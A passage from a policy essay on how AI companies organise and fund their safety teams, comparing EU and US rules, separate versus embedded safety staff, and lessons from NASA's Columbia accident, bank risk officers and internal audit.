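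Auditors would probably find compute easier to check than staff, because computing clusters keep records of which project used which chips and for how long, while job titles are a poor guide to how researchers spend the week. OpenAI already links its agent research jobs to safety cases, so it could presumably attach a budget category as well. Someone would still have to decide which categories count. They could sensibly start with the two in the institute's survey, immediate product safety and longer-term research, and set a separate minimum for each.

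A minimum for safety spending also has limits that better accounting would not fix. A company forced to triple its safety budget in a year might run out of good projects and fund weak ones. A team with a third of the budget could still lack the authority to delay a release.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules that apply to these companies requires a minimum number of safety staff or a minimum share of compute for safety work, or prevents a company from closing a safety team, though some come closer to doing so than others.

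The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. Three of its measures concern people and resources:

- **Measure 8.1** requires clear responsibility for managing severe risks. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, a committee of the company's supervisory board or another suitable independent body must oversee the process.
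- **Measure 8.2** requires management to give the people responsible appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and compute.
- **Measure 8.3** requires a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and the people who assess risks have enough independence to be objective.

"Appropriate" is open to interpretation, but a regulator can ask a company to justify its interpretation. Signatories must also keep records of their main risk decisions for at least ten years and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. The AI Office could therefore ask how much compute a safety team receives. The institute's survey did not cover this, and five US senators failed to find it out from OpenAI.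 Closing a safety team would not in itself break the code, but the company would have to show that somebody else had taken over the work with adequate resources.

Meta refused to sign the code, although it has named safety teams, and must still meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way. xAI signed the safety chapter but then appears to have lost most of its safety team. Enforcement against xAI would be a useful test of what "appropriate resources" means.

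California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and describe how they use "internal governance practices" to ensure they follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. If a framework promised a safety team of a certain size, the state could enforce that promise, which gives companies a reason to leave it out. Companies can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

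SB 53 protects individual employees better than it protects teams. A company may not retaliate against covered staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

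The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Safety teams do most of this work, so a reorganisation could change who qualifies. A researcher moved from a preparedness team to a product group might lose the protection, depending on their new duties. A company could also close a whole team for commercial reasons without retaliating against anyone.

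Illinois has adopted similar rules in SB 315 and added independent audits. An auditor could check whether a company has enough staff to follow its framework, though the number needed would still depend on the framework.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker because nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The reported terms include no minimum for staff or compute. The board committee would change little at OpenAI, which already has one. It would matter more at xAI, whose framework names no oversight body, if the committee had staff to tell it what the company's models can do.

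## Separate safety teams or safety work inside research groups

Executives at AI companies decide where to put safety staff, because no rule governs it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research executive, while Google moved its responsibility team out of the laboratory that builds its models. Each company said its move would give the staff more influence.

### The case for a separate team

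The first argument for separation is that people rewarded for releasing models tend to discount the risks. According to TNW, Jan Leike told the Financial Times in August 2026 that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a similar argument about banks, that traders choosing between profit and safety have usually had reasons to choose profit, and that risk staff who work too closely with them adopt their attitudes.

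A separate department doesn't remove this incentive if its members own shares in the company, as Joshua Achiam did at OpenAI, because a successful launch makes those shares more valuable whichever team they work on. Separation does remove the narrower pressure from a manager whose own performance depends on this month's release.

Long-term research is also at a disadvantage when executives set budgets every quarter, because a product can earn money next quarter and work on superintelligence can't. Zvi Mowshowitz thought such research needed its own project, but executives refused Superalignment's requests for compute even though it was a separate team. A team that no product depends on may be easier to refuse. Such research needs a reserved budget, which a company could also give to researchers inside a larger group.

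The third argument concerns accountability. TNW pointed out that when OpenAI had a single team for catastrophic risk, regulators, reporters and employees knew whose judgement to question afterwards. OpenAI has since named Saachi Jain as the executive in charge of this work, which partly answers the complaint. However, naming an owner may lead everyone else to conclude that risk is no longer their concern, and there is some evidence that this happened in banks.

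### The case for integration

Supporters of integration say that separate safety teams see models too late. Mark Chen made a version of this argument in his 2026 memo, as Altman and Brockman had in 2024 when they defended learning from each model in turn. If a safety team first tests a model when it is nearly finished, fixing a fault may mean repeating expensive training.

But a company can give a separate team earlier access by sharing saved versions of a model throughout training. OpenAI has agreed to do this for METR, and could do at least as much for its own employees.

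A second argument is that people ignore warnings from another department. In TNW's version, a central safety team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, because the people writing the assessments are not those closest to the models. Two weeks after Superalignment's leaders resigned, Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that several unnamed safety experts feared "an us-versus-them dynamic" and thought it might have been a mistake to keep the team apart from OpenAI's other researchers. Holmes added that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure, which seemed to give Altman more power.

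A written warning at least leaves a record. For example, reporters could compare the Microsoft ethics team's memo on Bing Image Creator with what the company did. If a researcher only mentions a worry to their own manager in conversation, there may be no record of it.

The last argument is that safety methods have to be part of a model's training. RLHF is the obvious example, and Google DeepMind's AGI safety team has given up its policy of avoiding current models. This is a good reason for safety researchers to work alongside the people who train models, but a much weaker reason for the head of training to decide whether the result is safe enough. A method that, unlike RLHF, made a model safer but less pleasant to use would need support from somebody not responsible for sales.

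The cases for integration and separation conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about where safety staff work and how early they see a model, while the second is mostly about who pays them and who can overrule them. A company could seat its evaluators among the researchers and still have someone outside research set their pay and budget. Investigators of a fatal accident at NASA recommended something similar.

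### NASA's safety organisation

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's structure and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission recommended that NASA create an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up an office at headquarters but did not give its head that authority. In 1990, government auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's centres still got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

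This was still true in 2003. The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from the centres, so the engineers checking its work depended on it for their livelihoods. At the Johnson Space Center, one official represented headquarters, the centre and the programme, and had to assess his own activities independently.

Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia but said very little. When other engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing, shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence they needed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought managers should have had to prove the shuttle was safe. OpenAI's new safety cases also put the burden of proof on showing that a system is safe.

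NASA also granted itself waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards it tracked that could destroy the shuttle and its crew, about three quarters of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority that alone could grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff.

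It based this advice partly on organisations with better records. The US Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, and the launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The launch comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups may also have differed in rockets, cargo and budgets.

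Some of the Board's findings favour integration. It criticised NASA for separating system safety engineers from mainstream engineering, which left them with too little influence on the shuttle's design. In the Navy's reactor programme, the engineers who set technical requirements are responsible for safety themselves rather than leaving it to a separate safety organisation. The Board therefore wanted safety expertise inside engineering, with funding and the final say outside the programme that had to meet the launch schedule.

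The accident also showed that a reorganisation can cause a loss of expertise. Boeing, a NASA contractor, had recently moved its analysis of debris damage from California to Houston. NASA had predicted in a risk assessment that the move would make flights more dangerous, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Much of the experience was lost in the move, and on Columbia's last flight the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California for the first time. They relied on a computer model to analyse debris 400 times larger than the objects it was designed for, and no safety staff intervened. The director of the Navy's reactor programme serves for at least eight years, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness team had three heads in less than three years.

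Like NASA, AI companies face schedule pressure and can mistake a run of successful launches for evidence of safety. But NASA had detailed technical requirements, so everyone knew when a manager was asking for an exception. AI companies have few requirements that precise, so an independent authority would have less to enforce until someone wrote more.

### Risk officers in banks

Banks resemble AI companies more closely in one respect, because they compete for profit and can impose much of the cost of a disaster on other people. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. They built an index of how powerful each bank's risk managers were. It covered:

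- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the directors overseeing risk had banking experience, and how often they met.

Banks that scored well on the index in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities when the financial crisis began and had a smaller fraction of bad loans in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself from 2000 to 2008, which removes permanent differences between banks. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference in scores), its tail risk, measured by its share losses on the market's worst days, fell by 0.62 standard deviations. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, the revised version later published in the Journal of Finance, covered 1995 to 2010 and again found lower tail risk at banks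 with higher scores.

Showing that the risk managers caused the improvement is harder, because a cautious bank may both avoid bad loans and hire a powerful risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledged this and used each bank's earlier risk to correct for it, and the result held. But a new chief executive who was more careful than the last could still have cut bad lending and strengthened the risk officer at the same time.

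A later study had a better test of cause and effect. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that had to create these positions with banks that already had them:

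*Effect = (change in risk at banks the law forced to act) − (change in risk at banks that already complied)*

If risk fell by 30 percent in both groups, for example, the effect would be zero, because something other than the new positions must explain the fall. The researchers found that risk declined after the law passed, but that the committees had no effect on it. They found weak evidence that the new risk officers increased it. A second comparison, between banks just above and just below the size thresholds, found no effect from either the committees or the officers.

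The two studies can both be right because the first measured how much power risk managers had, while the law examined in the second required only that the positions exist. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggested that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having a committee or an officer. If that also applies to AI, outsiders can learn little from the appointment of a head of preparedness until they know the person's rank and access to the board.

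*The Hazards of Expert Control*, a sociology paper by Dobbin, Pernell and Jung (2017), proposes an explanation for how a risk officer could make matters worse. It gives two reasons why banks bought more of the new and untested derivatives after they appointed chief risk officers. These officers aimed for the highest return at a given level of risk, which derivatives suited, and managers of trading desks policed their own behaviour less. Pernell said in a University of Toronto article that creating a senior risk position signalled to everyone else that somebody was already dealing with the problem.

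A large, well-publicised safety team could have the same effect on the researchers who train models, though the evidence comes from trading desks and may not transfer. Losses are also frequent enough to compare across banks, whereas no AI company has yet caused the kind of catastrophe safety teams try to prevent. The index would be easy to adapt. An AI company could publish whether its head of safety is among its five best-paid executives and how often the board's safety committee meets.

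### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk using a model called the three lines of defence. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed a version for AI companies:

| Line | Job | Who would do it in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| First | Build the products and manage their risks | Researchers and product developers, up to the chief technology or chief scientific officer |
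| Second | Advise the first line and challenge its decisions | Risk management, legal and compliance staff |
| Third | Check whether the first two lines work, and report to the board | Internal auditors |

Safety teams are hard to place in the table. They have the expertise for the second line, but Schuett observed that they rarely see managing the company's risks as their job, and he thought companies should probably not assign it to them. Another reason for caution is that a team cannot independently judge whether a safeguard it designed works.

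The third line, internal audit, exists because directors usually work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. Internal auditors are employees, but they answer to the board. In 2022, Schuett wrote that large technology companies had internal auditors but often neglected AI's risks to society, and that smaller laboratories such as OpenAI usually had no internal auditors.

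Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) developed the proposal and listed its weaknesses. Audits slow a company down, senior managers can win the auditors over, and success depends on individuals being able to spot practices that don't work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covered practical choices, including how to keep auditors independent without letting more people see the company's secrets, and how often to audit a business that changes every few months.

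It also proposed that auditors look beyond individual models. At OpenAI, they could check whether the company follows its own safety rules, which the first embedded assessments do not cover. Internal auditors would raise fewer worries about leaks, although outsiders would have to trust them.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent said their organisation used the model, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger drop in risk than managers of units without an audit. Critics also say the model puts so many people in charge of risk that nobody is really responsible for it.

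### One release under two structures

The structures differ in how they would handle a case like this. Suppose a company's rules require stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 50 percent on a test of help with biological weapons. A week before launch, a model scores 46 percent on one run and 55 percent on another. The head of research believes the second run was graded too generously, but the evaluator who ran the tests believes the model had too little time in the first. Repeating the test properly would take two weeks.

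If the evaluator belongs to a separate team, she may have received the model only ten days ago and know little about how the researchers trained it. She can't easily tell which score is wrong, and the people who could help her are busy with the launch. But her manager has no stake in the launch date and can put the 55 percent in writing. If the manager has a veto, the company can be made to wait two weeks, perhaps for a false alarm. If the manager can only advise, the company may launch anyway, though the objection will be on file if the board ever asks.

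If the evaluator works inside the research group, she has probably been testing early versions for two months. She might have seen the score rise, corrected the grading and persuaded a colleague to remove the training data that caused the rise, which would have prevented the dispute. If the dispute still happens, her manager, who wants to launch, decides which score to believe. He may sincerely think 46 percent is the better figure. The board then receives a report that the model is below the threshold and has no reason to ask about a second run.

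With three lines of defence, a risk officer outside the research group would have to see both scores. The officer could apply a rule the company wrote before anyone knew the results, such as counting the higher of two valid scores. The rule would sometimes delay a safe model, but it would spare the evaluator an argument with her manager. It would also work under either structure, if the officer has the authority to enforce it.

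Internal auditors would probably arrive too late to settle this dispute, a common complaint about them in other industries. But they could examine the company's last ten disputed tests. If the company had accepted the lower score in nine of them, the directors would see a pattern they could not have seen from a single case.

### What gives safety staff influence

Researchers have interviewed people who do this kind of work, mostly in ethics and responsible AI teams. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The ethics workers said engineers and product managers were friendly and keen to help. But the ethics workers' recommendations often had no effect, because senior leaders had given them little authority and few resources.

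Ethics staff had to rely on persuasion. Three things made this harder. Product launches set the timetable, so colleagues were likely to set aside requests that might delay a launch. Companies rewarded measurable results, and prevented harms are difficult to measure. Frequent reorganisations cut ethics staff off from the people they had learned to work with and from knowledge of how things got done, so they had to earn trust again with new colleagues.

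That last finding applies to both sides of the argument, since a company loses working relationships whether it moves its safety staff into research or back out. Ali and colleagues also found that people without institutional backing took a personal risk when they raised objections, and that those from marginalised backgrounds suffered most. Timnit Gebru's departure from Google is the best-known example of such an objection ending badly.

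The sample is limited. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many refused to be interviewed, some because of confidentiality agreements. The companies had at least 6,000 employees, so the findings may apply better to Google than to a young AI laboratory, where a researcher might talk directly to the chief executive.

Other studies suggest that these problems extended beyond the people who agreed to be interviewed. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), an earlier interview study, noted that companies assigned this work formally to some staff and only informally to others. Informal work is presumably dropped first when a deadline approaches. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 studies from six years and found meaningful progress, but also limited training, uneven support from employers and a shortage of methods designed for everyday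 work.

### The charge that safety teams lend companies credibility

Some critics think safety teams' lack of influence is deliberate. They accuse companies of "ethics washing", inventing or exaggerating a concern for ethics to protect their reputation. On this view, a safety team is useful to a company even if nobody follows its advice, because it reassures customers, regulators and potential recruits.

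Sociologists have a less conspiratorial explanation, called decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy under outside pressure but its everyday work changes little. Ali and colleagues describe a subtler form, in which staff do carry out the policy, but it has little connection to the result it was meant to achieve. For example, a safety team could run every test it had promised while the scores rarely changed a release. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and an outsider who checked only whether the tests took place would find nothing wrong.

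Some evidence from OpenAI supports the charge. By Leike's account, Superalignment helped the company keep staff, and its compute pledge won praise that it apparently did not deserve. RLHF and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are evidence against the charge. The pauses were a bigger sacrifice than a company would normally make for appearances, although OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure by then.

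People who stay in these jobs often argue that leaving would give up their influence. An employee can see unreleased models and argue for another week of testing, and if everyone who worries about the risks resigns, the company will replace them with people who worry less. David Robinson took this argument seriously when he left OpenAI, although he did not think he could realistically have changed the company.

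The reply assumes that the employee has influence to lose by resigning. Ilya Sutskever had a good deal, as his Superalignment colleagues found after he left, but many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had very little. Resigning can also be influential. After Leike complained publicly, reporters and senators pressed OpenAI about the missing compute. But an employee can use this tactic only once, and a junior researcher who resigns may attract no attention.

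Staff deciding whether to stay could list the expensive things the company did in the past year because their team asked for them. An empty list would suggest that their presence adds more to the company's credibility than to their influence over its decisions.
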